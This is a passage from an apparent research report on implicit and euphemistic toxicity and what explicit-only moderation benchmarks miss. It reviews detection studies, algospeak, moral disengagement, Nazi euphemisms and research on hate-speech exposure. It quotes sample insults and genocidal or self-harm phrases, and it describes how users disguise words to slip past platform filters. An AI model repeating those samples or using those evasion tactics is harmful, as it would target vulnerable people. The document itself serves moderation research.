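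The best automatic system used GPT-3 to make the implied insult explicit. GPT-3 wrote 100 continuations of each sentence, and RoBERTa, a smaller language model, classified the sentence together with these continuations. For example, after "You are a master of doom and gloom", GPT-3 wrote "You are a self-absorbed whiner", which is much easier to recognise as abuse.

The human result is slightly inflated because the annotator's own vote counted towards the majority label. Even so, a single annotator missed about a third of the sentences that most annotators called abusive. A benchmark with one annotator per text would therefore contain many wrong labels for this kind of abuse.

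A list of known phrases would not help much, because only 4.4 per cent of the insults contained a fixed idiom such as "not the sharpest tool in the box". But 72.7 per cent attributed something odd to the person, as in "Your main hobby must be letting life pass you by". When the researchers marked this and five other features by hand, a simple classifier reached an F1 of 75.6, but their attempts to extract the features automatically did not work well.

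The choice of harmless examples affected F1 more than the choice of classifier. RoBERTa's F1 rose from 64.5 to 95.7 when Wiegand and colleagues replaced their harmless sentences with ordinary non-abusive tweets, and to 82.2 when they used harmless sentences that GPT-3 had written from the same fragments. A benchmark builder who added euphemistic insults to an existing collection of harmless posts could therefore conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

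These scores are outdated, since GPT-3 is several generations behind current models. Somewhat newer evidence comes from *Beyond Negative Stereotypes* (Lommel, Eder and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4 on another kind of mildly worded abuse, stereotypes that contain nothing openly negative, such as "Women make good cooks". GPT-4 had an F1 of 63.9 when asked simply whether a sentence was offensive, and 67.4 when told to answer "yes" at the slightest suspicion. A classifier that combined GPT-4's explanations with training on the dataset reached 70.2, compared with 76.9 for one human annotator. GPT-4 is also old by now, and recognizing a stereotype about women requires different knowledge from recognizing a personal insult, so these figures do not establish how well current models detect euphemistic abuse.

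### How severe readers find them

The same study compared the severity of six kinds of implicit abuse. Lommel and colleagues took 20 examples of each kind and showed crowd workers pairs of these examples, without naming the kinds. The workers chose the more abusive example or rated the two as equal.

| Kind of abuse | Rated more abusive | Rated less abusive |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm about protected groups or their members | 60.7% | 20.4% |
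| White grievance | 60.4% | 20.7% |
| Jibes from a Reddit forum for mocking people | 43.3% | 36.7% |
| Stereotypes without negative wording | 34.9% | 46.8% |
| Abusive comparisons | 25.3% | 56.8% |
| Euphemistic abuse | 21.0% | 62.9% |

Euphemistic abuse was detected least reliably, below even stereotypes that sound neutral or complimentary. The mild wording may not be the only reason, because the euphemistic insults address an unspecified "you", whereas the sarcasm, the grievance and the stereotypes concern whole groups. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare mild and harsh versions of the same insult against the same target.

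The ratings also concern single sentences, so they are weak evidence of how dozens of such remarks a day affect someone. But they give a platform with few reviewers a reason to deal with other implicit abuse first. A benchmark that covers euphemistic abuse should report results for it separately, since an average would give a missed joke about someone's dullness the same weight as a missed attack on a minority.

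### Mild names for harmful acts

Most research on detecting euphemisms is not about abuse. For *CATs are Fuzzy PETs*, Gavidia, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected "potentially euphemistic terms", which soften a sensitive subject in at least some contexts. They took the terms from dictionaries, websites for language learners and their own knowledge, then searched American web texts for examples. "Between jobs", for instance, is a euphemism when it means unemployed but literal when someone is choosing between two job offers. The corpus contains 1,382 euphemistic and 583 literal examples, covering 129 terms.

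Many of the terms are harmless, such as "senior citizen", "pass away" and "pre-owned", but the list also includes "ethnic cleansing", "detainee" and "enhanced interrogation techniques". These three are among the 71 terms for which the corpus has only euphemistic examples. A system trained on the corpus can therefore learn to mark every mention of "ethnic cleansing" as a euphemism, regardless of who wrote it and why.

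Three invented sentences show why such a mark is a poor guide to hostility:

- A reporter writes, "The tribunal heard evidence of ethnic cleansing in the valley."
- A critic writes, "Enhanced interrogation techniques are torture, and the officials who approved them should stand trial."
- A supporter writes, "Ethnic cleansing is the only way to make this region safe."

All three sentences contain a listed term, but only the supporter's is hostile to the victims. Replacing "ethnic cleansing" with a blunter term would not make the reporter's sentence toxic or the supporter's harmless. A moderation system has to work out what the writer claims about the act, and the euphemism gives little evidence of that.

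An official's defence of torture as "enhanced interrogation" is harder to classify. The statement may help to excuse serious harm, but it does not necessarily insult or demean anyone. A platform could prohibit praise or justification of torture under a separate rule. If a benchmark builder labelled the statement toxic because it contains the phrase, a critic's statement quoting the phrase would receive the same label.

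Systems can identify euphemisms quite well. *A Report on the Euphemisms Detection Shared Task* (Lee, Feldman and Peng, 2022) describes a competition in which 13 teams tried to separate euphemistic from literal uses in this corpus. The best system reached a macro F1 of 0.88, and an unmodified RoBERTa reached up to 0.84. Part of this success may come from memorising terms, because about 40 per cent of the examples contain a term that is always euphemistic in the corpus. A version of RoBERTa scored 0.74 on terms it had not seen in training.

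People also disagree about what counts as a euphemism, which limits how such scores can be interpreted. Five annotators labelled 500 of the sentences, and their agreement was only 0.42 (Krippendorff's alpha). In one sentence about a Palestinian "freedom fighter", some took the phrase literally, while another read it as a mild term for someone who uses violence for political ends. Gavidia and colleagues also found that annotators disagreed over standard terms such as "disabled", which some saw as a euphemism and others as the normal word.

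The competition data were of little use for finding insults, and the two tasks have little in common beyond the word "euphemism". Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on the data and counted every euphemism it detected in their own dataset as abuse. Its F1 was 52.6. Its recall averaged 52.8 per cent over abusive and harmless sentences, barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Some researchers also count code words for drugs or weapons as euphemisms, though Lee and colleagues exclude code words from their definition. A developer who reads that a model is good at detecting euphemisms should therefore check whether the test involved insults, polite expressions or code words.

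### The euphemism treadmill

A polite word can become offensive when people look down on what it refers to. They then adopt a new polite word, which may also become offensive. "Mentally retarded", for example, was once a respectful replacement for the medical terms "idiot" and "imbecile", and many people now consider it a slur. The psychologist Steven Pinker named this process the euphemism treadmill.

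Gavidia and colleagues replaced each euphemism with its literal meaning and used a language model to rate how offensive the text was before and after. The change in score gives a rough idea of how much each term still softens a text. On average, the offensiveness score rose by 30 per cent. It rose by 23 per cent for "enhanced interrogation techniques" but by only 0.2 per cent for "ethnic cleansing". This suggests that "ethnic cleansing" now sounds about as bad as what it stands for, which would fit its common use as an accusation. However, there were only 20 examples of "ethnic cleansing" and six of "enhanced interrogation techniques", and the scores come from a single model trained on tweets.

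The euphemism treadmill moves the boundary between explicit and implicit toxicity over time. Under the word test, an insult that uses a polite term is implicit, but it becomes explicit once the term is offensive enough to be added to the word list. Benchmark builders who use word lists therefore need to record the version, or later researchers will not be able to tell which texts the benchmark left out.

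### Why people use algospeak

Algospeak includes emojis, invented words and misspellings such as "seggs" for "sex". *Stronger Together* (2025) associates it with sensitive topics and treats dog whistles as more specific to hate speech. People who use algospeak often don't know whether the filter they are trying to avoid exists. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that people change their behaviour because of their beliefs about algorithms, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

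Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024), in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, surveyed 627 TikTok users in the United Kingdom. Users from marginalised groups often felt that TikTok had removed or suppressed posts of theirs that followed its rules. The survey recorded what users believed, so it does not prove that TikTok treated them unfairly, but the belief is enough to explain why someone would write "le$bean" instead of "lesbian".

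Ungless later examined the motives for algospeak directly and summarised the results on the mxeddie blog, in *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape*. Ungless found that the main influence is what a post is about, with substitutions common for subjects that people believe TikTok moderates. For some users, particularly Black users, algospeak is also a chance to be creative with language.

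The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun studied these substitutions with Alexia Fawcett in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*. In Illinois News Bureau's *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, a 2024 interview, Calhoun says that people of all backgrounds use them, but that those who expressed the most fear of suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. Many examples came from Black, transgender or queer creators. Calhoun also describes how a substitute can become a sign of belonging. After TikTok's text-to-speech feature mispronounced "le$bean" as "le dollar bean", lesbian users adopted the phrase as a name for themselves.

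A classifier that treated substitution as a sign of hate would therefore penalise many people who already expect unfair treatment, and would also flag people who report on hate. The New Inquiry's *Tiktok LLM* describes a video in which a woman, in front of a photo of masked men with swastika flags, warns that "Yahtzees" are demonstrating in Florida. The substitution shows only that she expected the word "Nazis" to cause trouble.

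Some people use algospeak to hide harmful material. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) cites "th!nsp0", a disguised spelling of "thinspo", or images that encourage extreme thinness. It also notes that banning words encourages users to invent more substitutes. Algospeak has drawbacks in harmless posts too. The blog post on "grape", a substitute for "rape", argues that such words make it harder for survivors to find support and for others to block distressing content, and can make the subject seem trivial.

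A better approach is to work out the ordinary meaning first and then judge the message. "She unalived the spider" and "Go unalive yourself" contain the same substitute, but only the second is an attack. However, replacing a substitute with the ordinary word can lose meaning. Calhoun mentions "Isnotreal" and "Israhell", which signal that the writer opposes Israel's war on Palestinians. A program that turned both back into "Israel" would remove that signal before judging the message.

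*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested five levels of disguised wording on COVID-19 misinformation, using seven language models in place of human readers. Heavier disguise made the posts harder to detect but also harder to understand. If human readers have the same difficulty, users who want a wide audience have to keep their substitutes recognisable, which also gives moderation systems a chance to interpret them.

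## Whether euphemism makes dehumanising treatment seem normal

One argument for widening toxicity benchmarks starts from euphemistic labelling, the practice of giving a harmful act a mild name. If mild names make people more comfortable with the mistreatment of a group, a system that looks only for offensive wording misses language that could do more damage than an insult. The argument has four premises:

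1. Mild names make harmful acts more acceptable.
2. They also do so when the victims belong to a group that people dislike.
3. Repeated exposure to such language changes what people regard as normal.
4. Moderation that finds such language reduces the harm.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for missing evidence for another. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent.

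### Bandura's account of moral disengagement

Most people would feel guilty about treating someone cruelly, yet ordinary people have taken part in torture and massacres. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, argues that moral standards restrain people only as long as they expect to condemn themselves for breaking them. People have many ways to avoid that self-condemnation, which he calls moral disengagement. He groups them by what the person reinterprets:

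| What the person reinterprets | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Moral justification, euphemistic labelling, comparison with something worse | Describing a bombing raid as "servicing the target" |
| Their own part in it | Shifting responsibility to superiors or spreading it across a group | Camp staff who claimed that they only carried out orders |
| The consequences | Ignoring, minimising or disbelieving the harm | An arms dealer who avoided learning how buyers used his weapons |
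| The victims | Dehumanisation, blame | Greek torturers who called their victims "worms" |

Euphemistic labelling and dehumanisation are therefore separate mechanisms. A pilot who talks of "servicing a target" makes the bombing sound like maintenance but doesn't describe the people below. When a torturer calls a prisoner a worm, the insult degrades the prisoner without disguising the torture. Some expressions do both, such as "collateral damage", which describes civilians killed by bombs as a by-product and so obscures both the people and the killing.

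Bandura thinks the mechanisms usually work together. He describes a prison guard who helped at 126 executions by strapping the prisoner's legs to the chair. The guard pointed out that he was not the executioner, called his extra pay good money for "baby-sitting", and said that after a while it was just another job. The case involves division of labour, euphemism and habit, so it doesn't show how much the euphemism contributed.

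A 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues separated the effects of some of the mechanisms. Participants supervised a group of problem solvers and could punish poor work with electric shocks of varying strength, although no one received a shock. The supervisors heard the group described in humanising, neutral or animal-like terms, and they chose the punishment either alone or jointly. They punished the dehumanised group more severely, especially when they shared responsibility. When the shocks failed to improve performance, they sharply increased the dehumanised group's punishment. The experiment is good evidence that dehumanising descriptions can affect behaviour, but it did not test euphemism.

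In *Situationally Selective Activation of Moral Disengagement Mechanisms in School Bullying*, Thornberg, Daremark and colleagues (2020) measured both mechanisms at once. They asked 706 Swedish students aged 10 to 20 to imagine teasing someone in four situations and to rate excuses for it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For example, calling the teasing a joke counted as euphemistic labelling.

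| Imagined situation | Euphemistic labelling | Dehumanisation |
|---|---|---|
| The victim had been mean to a friend | 2.09 | 1.64 |
| The victim was kind and well liked | 2.24 | 1.30 |
| A whole group did the teasing | 2.08 | 1.46 |
| Onlookers laughed | 2.31 | 1.48 |

The students dehumanised a kind victim least, but they were slightly more willing to use a euphemism for teasing that person than for teasing a mean one. People may rely on euphemism when they cannot find fault with the victim. Euphemism and dehumanisation would then partly replace each other instead of adding up. However, the differences in euphemistic labelling are small, and imagined teasing is very different from organised violence.

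### Mild names make acts look better

*Controlling the narrative* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of wording on 1,906 people in the United States. Participants read short statements about what someone had done, each with either an agreeable or a disagreeable term. *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) gives the example of Emily, who works at either a "meat processing plant" or a "slaughterhouse".

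In the first two of four studies, participants rated how far they agreed with the action and whether the statement was true, deceptive or a lie. In the third, they judged the person who made the statement. In the fourth, some participants also received facts about the event. People judged actions more favourably when the description used the agreeable term, and the extra facts reduced this effect without removing it. They considered both kinds of description largely truthful, and they rated speakers who used them as more moral and trustworthy than liars. A euphemism can therefore influence readers without making them suspicious of the writer.

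The design does not show how much of the difference comes from the mild term. If "slaughterhouse" makes people disapprove and "meat processing plant" has no effect, the two ratings would differ just as they would if only the mild term had an effect. Participants also judged fictional people from an unknown speaker's description, whereas readers on social media often know whose side a writer is on.

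*The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers* (Walker, 2023), a dissertation, reports eight experiments with 4,828 participants. Some compared politically loaded terms, such as "expand voting rights" and "reduce election security", with a neutral description of the same changes to voting rules. Partisans trusted speakers who used their own side's terms more than speakers who used the neutral description, and they distrusted speakers who used the other side's terms. When Democrats and Republicans each read terms that suited their own side, their opinions of the events moved further apart.

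Euphemisms may affect people's judgements because they convey different information from plainer terms. Farrow, Grolleau and Mzoughi (2021), in *‘Let’s call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’*, note that "facilitating payments" may suggest payment for a legitimate service, whereas "bribes" does not. Someone who judges the payments less harshly may therefore believe that something less serious happened. This would explain why factual details weakened the effect in the fourth study by Walker and colleagues. It would also mean that the euphemism misinformed readers about the act without making them more tolerant of it.

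Misunderstanding probably explains only part of euphemism's effect. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports experiments on bribery and fraud with 3,081 participants in total. People who read a euphemism for these acts considered them less serious, and were therefore less inclined to punish those responsible. When the researchers prompted participants to translate the euphemism back into plain language, the effect on both judgements shrank but did not disappear, even though participants then had the plain meaning in front of them.

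Farrow and colleagues found similar effects in France. Their participants read descriptions of six ethical or unethical business practices, worded either plainly or euphemistically. Those who read the euphemisms judged the unethical practices less harshly and the ethical ones more favourably. Most of the euphemisms also changed how willing people said they were to sign a petition for or against the practice. The effect persisted even among people who regarded companies as hypocritical.

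All these studies measured opinions or stated intentions. Bandura cites a 1975 experiment on behaviour by Edward Diener and colleagues, in which people acted much more cruelly when assaults had a harmless-sounding name than when they were called aggression.

Overall, there is good evidence that mild names improve people's opinion of an act. But the argument for a wider benchmark needs evidence that mild names make the act seem acceptable, and people can see an act as less serious while still finding it unacceptable. For example, a lower average rating for the severity of fraud does not show how many people, if any, stopped objecting to it. In a review of research on framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude that wording is powerful but that its effects are not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves or others.

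### Acts against disliked groups

These experiments varied the wording of an act but not the group its victims belonged to, and bribery and fraud often have no easily identifiable victim. Applying the results to the treatment of minorities therefore requires an assumption about how dislike of a group changes the effect of the wording.

Disliking a group could strengthen or weaken the effect of euphemism. Someone who dislikes refugees may welcome a mild word for detaining them because it removes any guilt they still feel. But they may already approve of the detention, so the word would change little. Suppose people rate the acceptability of a deportation from 1 to 7, and mild wording raises the average from 2 to 3 for a group they like but only from 5 to 5.2 for one they dislike. Euphemism would then have less effect for the disliked group, which is the case that matters most to the argument.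 An experiment that varied both the wording and the group would show whether this happens.

Nazi Germany is the best-known historical case. Its officials wrote "special treatment" when they meant killing, and "evacuation" or "resettlement" when they meant deportation, often to a death camp. They called the genocide the "Final Solution of the Jewish question". In 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had a statistical report on the fate of Europe's Jews edited to replace "special treatment" with wording about transport to the east, apparently because too many readers knew by then what the original phrase meant.

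These expressions concealed the killing from outsiders and may also have allowed officials to organise it without naming it. Only the second effect would be moral disengagement. The documents cannot show whether a clerk who processed orders for "special treatment" would have refused to process orders for murder. But they show that an administration can describe extreme violence in bland language, which a filter that flags hostile words would miss.

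The Nazi regime used euphemisms for its acts, while its propaganda compared its Jewish victims to vermin and disease. The two kinds of language often appeared in different texts for different readers. This fits Bandura's view that euphemism and dehumanisation complement each other, but it does not establish that either made the other more effective.

### Mental-state language in Nazi propaganda

Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, looked for a less obvious form of dehumanisation, the denial that people have minds. Psychologists distinguish two aspects of having a mind, experience (the capacity to feel, for example, pain or joy) and agency (the capacity to think, plan and act on purpose). Recognising that someone can feel tends to increase moral concern for that person. If dehumanisation helps bring about violence by reducing this concern, propaganda should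 have mentioned the feelings of Jews less and less in the years before the Holocaust.

The researchers extracted 57,011 words about Jews from 140 items in an archive of propaganda translated into English. The items were published between November 1927 and April 1945, and the researchers took passages on other subjects from the same items for comparison. They used a dictionary of 326 terms, such as "hurt" and "enjoy" for experience or "plan" and "think" for agency, to measure the share of mental-state words in each month. Their statistical model estimated the trend before July 1941, which they treat as the start of the Holocaust, any jump at that point, and any change in the trend afterwards.

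| Kind of word | Passages about Jews | Other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Experience, before July 1941 | Fell | Rose |
| Agency, before July 1941 | No significant trend | Rose |
| Experience, at the start of the Holocaust | No significant jump | No significant jump |
| Agency, at the start of the Holocaust | Jumped by 0.47 | Jumped by 0.45 |

Experience words declined before the Holocaust, as the theory of moral disengagement predicts. This decline does not seem to reflect a general increase in hostile language, because negative emotion words showed no trend in the same period. Words about health, purity and death became more frequent, in line with the comparison of Jews to a disease.

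After July 1941, the propaganda about Jews contained more words for intention and malice, such as "plans", "evil" and "sadistic". Landry and colleagues suggest that the propagandists had begun to demonise Jews, portraying them as capable of complex plans but morally less than human. However, agency words increased by almost as much in the passages on other subjects, so the increase may reflect a change in wartime propaganda as a whole. The particular words that became more common are stronger evidence of demonisation, as is the later trend, in which agency words fell in the other passages but, if anything, rose in those about Jews.

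Landry and colleagues call their results suggestive, and their data have serious gaps. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, with 81 per cent of months missing before the Holocaust and 44 per cent afterwards. A single person selected the passages. Experience words declined by 0.004 percentage points a month, which adds up to less than one word in a hundred over the period before July 1941. The p-value was 0.032, so if there were no real trend, one at least this strong would still appear by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Landry and colleagues tested agency and experience separately without correcting for the number of tests. A standard correction for even two tests would require a p-value below 0.025, and the decline would no longer count as statistically significant.

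The study also did not measure euphemisms such as "special treatment", because it examined how propagandists described the victims, not the terms used for what officials did to them.

### Does dehumanisation cause violence or accompany it?

Landry and colleagues summarise two objections from scholars who doubt that dehumanisation matters much for mass violence. The first is that perpetrators often attack people because they believe those people have evil intentions, which requires attributing minds to them. The second is that perpetrators who enjoy humiliating their victims must realise that the victims can suffer, since an object cannot be humiliated. The demonising words in the later propaganda fit the first objection at least as well as the idea that Jews had come to seem mindless.

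The effect may depend on the purpose of the violence. Landry and colleagues cite research that links denying victims' minds to instrumental violence, which harms people as a means to something else, such as taking their land. A perpetrator with this aim benefits from not thinking about the victims' feelings, whereas one who wants revenge may want them to feel pain.

It is also uncertain whether dehumanisation leads to mistreatment or results from it. Bandura repeats Primo Levi's account of a Nazi camp commandant who, when asked why the Nazis degraded people they were going to kill anyway, said that it made the work less distressing for those who operated the gas chambers. In this account, earlier mistreatment produced the dehumanisation that helped people to kill, so each may cause the other. A decline in certain words before a genocide cannot show which causes which, because economic crisis,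 new laws and political decisions could have changed both the propaganda and the policy.

Animal comparisons may also do harm without making anyone seem less human. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* attributes their effect to making the people they target seem less socially desirable. If this is right, a reader who sees a group called "snakes" may conclude that its members are treacherous while still thinking of them as people. The language would still be dangerous, so a moderation system should detect it. But the danger would not depend on psychological dehumanisation, and researchers could not infer what readers believe from the metaphor alone.

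### Measuring dehumanising language

Since beliefs are hard to observe, computational researchers look for signs of them in language. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) selects four components of dehumanisation that a program could measure: negative evaluation of a group, denial of its agency, moral disgust, and comparison with vermin.

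Even negative evaluation was hard to measure well. The simplest method averages how positive or negative the words in a paragraph are. But in "A violently attacked B", the negative words are not a criticism of B. A second method uses a dictionary of verbs that records the writer's likely attitude to each participant. For "attack", the scores are −0.6 for the attacker and 0.23 for the victim. This method is more precise but only works for sentences with a suitable verb. A third method trains a model on a large collection of text and checks which words occur in contexts similar to those of the group's name.

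Mendelsohn and colleagues applied the framework to articles about LGBTQ people in the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2015. The descriptions became more humanising over time, but "homosexual" became much more strongly associated with dehumanising language than "gay". Neither word is a slur, and the newspaper had once used "homosexual" almost exclusively. A benchmark based on offensive wording would miss this difference, though most sentences containing "homosexual" are not attacks and should not count as toxic.

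They also describe a 2012 survey experiment that comes closer to testing how wording affects attitudes to a group. People who read about "homosexual rights" expressed less support for those rights than people who read about "gay and lesbian rights". Most of the difference came from people with strongly authoritarian attitudes. However, the experiment varied only the name of the group, so it did not test euphemisms for harmful acts.

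Mendelsohn and Budak (2025), in *When People are Floods*, studied metaphors for immigrants in 400,000 American tweets from 2018 and 2019. They looked for seven comparisons: animals, vermin, parasites, water, physical pressure, commodities and war. "Immigrants are pouring in" contains no insult, but it presents people as a flood against which a country needs a barrier. The researchers asked a language model to find metaphorical words and calculated

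score = number of metaphorical expressions / log(number of words + 1)

A six-word tweet with one water metaphor scores 0.51. This score was added to a measure of how closely the whole tweet resembled typical sentences with the same metaphor, so that the result did not depend on single words.

Conservative authors used dehumanising metaphors more than liberal authors overall, and more so the further right they were. Among liberals, those on the far left used more creature metaphors, while moderates used more object metaphors. Tweets with creature metaphors also received more retweets, mainly when their authors were liberal. Some pro-immigration writers also use dehumanising metaphors, especially "waves" of people, so a metaphor does not reliably indicate hostility. Retweets do not show that readers changed their views, since people may share a post because they already agree with it or because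 it outrages them.

People often disagree about whether they are reading a metaphor. Agreement among the crowd workers who labelled tweets for the study was only 0.32 (Krippendorff's alpha), compared with 0.67 for the two authors.

Mendelsohn and Budak review earlier experiments on the effects of such metaphors, which had mixed results. In one, animal metaphors increased support for restricting immigration, and in another, water metaphors increased support for a border wall. Comparisons with animals and vermin raised support for privately run detention centres only among people already prejudiced against Latinos, which suggests that dehumanising language can have a greater effect when readers dislike the group. But in the same study, these metaphors made Republicans more opposed to detention centres. Other researchers found that comparing refugees to criminals moved right-wing populist voters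 away from anti-immigration positions.

These reversals may occur because readers notice an inflammatory metaphor and examine the message more critically. If so, milder wording might persuade people who would reject open hostility. This is the best reason in the literature to suspect that euphemism affects how disliked groups are treated. It is still an inference, because the experiments tested metaphors for people rather than mild names for how those people were treated.

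### Repeated exposure and changing norms

A euphemism in one sentence may make an act look better, but reading that sentence does not make a society accept the act. *Hate speech and hate-based harassment in online games* (Wells, Romhányi and Steinkuehler, 2025) describes normalisation as a social process in which ideas once considered extreme become so familiar that they no longer seem dangerous or provoke objections. To observe this process, researchers would have to follow people over time and measure what they consider acceptable or believe others accept.

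*Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) comes closer to this than the euphemism experiments. It reports two surveys, of 1,007 adults and 682 adolescents, and an experiment with 76 students. The proposed mechanism is that people who often encounter hate speech stop being upset by it, and then keep more distance from the groups it attacks. In the first survey, Polish adults who often encountered hate speech were less sensitive to it and more prejudiced. According to ISRA's *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, the experiment confirmed that exposure caused the change, and the pattern was particularly strong among adolescents.

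The surveys alone could not establish this, because prejudiced people may spend more time where hate speech is common. The experiment avoids that problem, but its sample of 76 gives an imprecise estimate, and a laboratory session cannot reproduce years of online reading.

The adult survey used openly hostile material. Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance* describes it as six angry, derogatory statements, three about Muslims and three about gay men and lesbians. A benchmark restricted to explicit toxicity would already cover much of this language.

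In *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms*, Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023) used brain imaging to examine how exposure to hate speech affects empathy. They randomly assigned 30 Polish adults to two groups of 15. One group read online comments attacking Arab and Muslim migrants, and the other read comments on unrelated political and economic issues. Both groups then read short stories about Polish or Arab men, some of whom were in pain, for example from a cut finger.

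In participants who had read the hateful comments, the right temporoparietal junction, a part of the brain involved in taking another person's perspective, responded less to others' pain, whether the sufferer was Polish or Arab. This supports the possibility that hate speech dulls readers' response to everyone, rather than widening the gap between their empathy for Poles and for Arabs or reducing only the attention they pay to the minds of Arabs. But 30 people is a small sample, and weaker activity in one region does not show that someone has become less caring or that a norm has changed.

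The comments ranged from mildly negative to offensive. One called for Europe to be defended against "the hordes", a dehumanising metaphor without a slur. But the researchers did not compare mild comments with offensive ones or test euphemisms for harmful acts.

Neither the research on euphemisms nor the research on exposure to hate tests the whole claim that repeated euphemisms make the mistreatment of a group seem normal. The euphemism studies test how wording affects people's judgement of an act, mostly after a single reading. The exposure studies test how largely open hate affects people's attitudes or responses.

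Two surveys deal with norms more directly. Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020), in *Media of Contempt*, asked 1,060 Polish adults where they got their news and questioned 628 people six months later about anti-Muslim hate speech. Frequent social media users considered such speech more normal than people who relied on traditional media did, and were more prejudiced against Muslims. Perceived normality may explain part of the link between social media use and prejudice. But the researchers measured perceived normality and prejudice at the same time, so prejudice may equally have made hate speech seem normal.

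Wells and colleagues surveyed 602 players of online games, aged 13 to 25. About 85 per cent had encountered some form of hate speech while playing. Some examples in the survey, such as "white genocide is real", contained no offensive words, so the study covers some hostility that a lexicon would miss. Players rated the examples as moderately dangerous on average, at 3.8 out of 5, which suggests that most had not come to see such claims as harmless.

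Players who were not targets were more accepting of hate speech and harassment. Wells and colleagues suggest that these players may eventually dominate the games if the targets leave. A community could then become more tolerant of hate even if no one in it changed their mind. That effect would be a reason to act against veiled attacks that drive people away, but it has little to do with euphemisms for harmful acts.

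Repetition can also weaken a euphemism, as it may have done with "ethnic cleansing". Himmler's change to the statistical report suggests the same. Familiarity could therefore make an act seem ordinary or make its mild name sound sinister, probably depending on whether people learn what the name refers to.

To test whether euphemism makes dehumanising treatment seem normal, researchers could have people spend several weeks reading news posts about the harsh treatment of a minority. They would randomly assign each person to read mild, plain or openly hateful descriptions of it. Afterwards, the researchers would ask participants whether they approved of the treatment and whether they thought others did. Repeating the experiment with a well-liked group would show whether the effect depends on dislike of the group.

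### Would moderation reduce the harm?

None of the experiments on euphemism or exposure to hate described here included moderation, so they cannot show whether finding and removing such language on a platform would reduce any harm it does.

According to PsyPost's *New political psychology research models the epidemic-like spread of hate speech*, hate speech rose steadily between 2016 and 2018 on Gab, a social network that deliberately had no rules against it. As hate speech increased, new members became hateful more quickly, and hateful users were more likely to become popular. This fits the idea that people adapt to the norms they encounter. But Gab's lack of rules may have attracted people who wanted to post hate speech, and without a comparable moderated network nobody can tell how much difference moderators would have made. The evidence about euphemisms is also only indirect, because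 the findings concern hate speech in general.

Removing euphemisms could fail for reasons that do not apply to slurs. A platform that removed every post containing a euphemism would also remove posts that use it to criticise the act it describes. Writers could switch to another euphemism, as Himmler did. If a government agency uses a euphemism for its own policy, readers will see it in the news even if no post contains it.

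The experiments suggest that adding information may work better than removing posts. Factual details weakened the effect of euphemisms in Walker and colleagues' study, and plain wording did so in the experiments on bribery and fraud. A platform could therefore add a plain description of the act to a post that uses a misleading name for it. Neither remedy eliminated the effect. Both studies tested individual judgements in an experiment, so a platform would need to find out whether readers pay attention to such notes. For open hate, Pluta and colleagues mention recent findings that exercises to increase empathy can make people more sensitive to hate speech and less supportive of it.

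The argument also does not fit the benchmarks it is meant to change. If all four premises were true, they would justify searching for texts that play down the mistreatment of a group, but they would not show that a system should detect sarcasm, coded insults or mildly worded jibes. Many texts that play down mistreatment attack nobody, so a memo about "special treatment" or an official's defence of "enhanced interrogation" would need a separate rule instead of a toxicity label.

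A toxicity benchmark can include veiled attacks simply because they are hostile. A sarcastic post that demeans refugees is hostile to them whether or not it changes what other people consider normal.

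## How much toxicity an explicit-only benchmark misses

The case for including implicit toxicity in a benchmark depends partly on how much of it moderation systems miss. In an invented example, a platform receives 1,000 toxic posts, 600 explicit and 400 implicit. Its moderation system catches 90 per cent of the explicit posts (540) and 20 per cent of the implicit ones (80).

On an explicit-only benchmark, this system has a recall of 90 per cent. Its recall over all toxic posts is 62 per cent (620 of 1,000). Of the 380 toxic posts it misses, only 60 are explicit.

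The difference between the two recall figures depends on how common implicit toxicity is:

hidden error = implicit share of toxic posts × (recall on explicit posts − recall on implicit posts)

In the example, the hidden error is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.2), or 28 percentage points. It would be small if nearly all toxic posts were explicit, and it would be zero if the system caught explicit and implicit toxicity equally often.

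The share of hateful or abusive posts that are implicit varies widely between existing datasets. Bokaei and colleagues classed 7 per cent of their hateful Persian tweets as implicit. In the English datasets that Wiegand and colleagues checked against a lexicon, between 23 and 67 per cent of the abusive posts contained no listed word. Brook and Markov (2025) note in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* that 33 per cent of the tweets in *Latent Hatred* are implicit hate and 5 per cent are explicit hate, so about 87 per cent of its hateful tweets are implicit. The table applies the invented system's two recall values to these shares.

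| Implicit share | Where it occurs | Recall over all toxic posts | Hidden error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Persian tweets | 85% | 5 points |
| 23% | Google's Toxic Comment Classification Challenge | 74% | 16 points |
| 40% | Invented example | 62% | 28 points |
| 67% | Kumar dataset | 43% | 47 points |
| 87% | *Latent Hatred* | 29% | 61 points |

These shares partly reflect how the builders collected and labelled their texts, so a platform would have to label a random sample of its own posts to find out which row best matches them. Researchers have more evidence about the formula's other part, the difference in recall.

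### Hostile arguments in reasonable language

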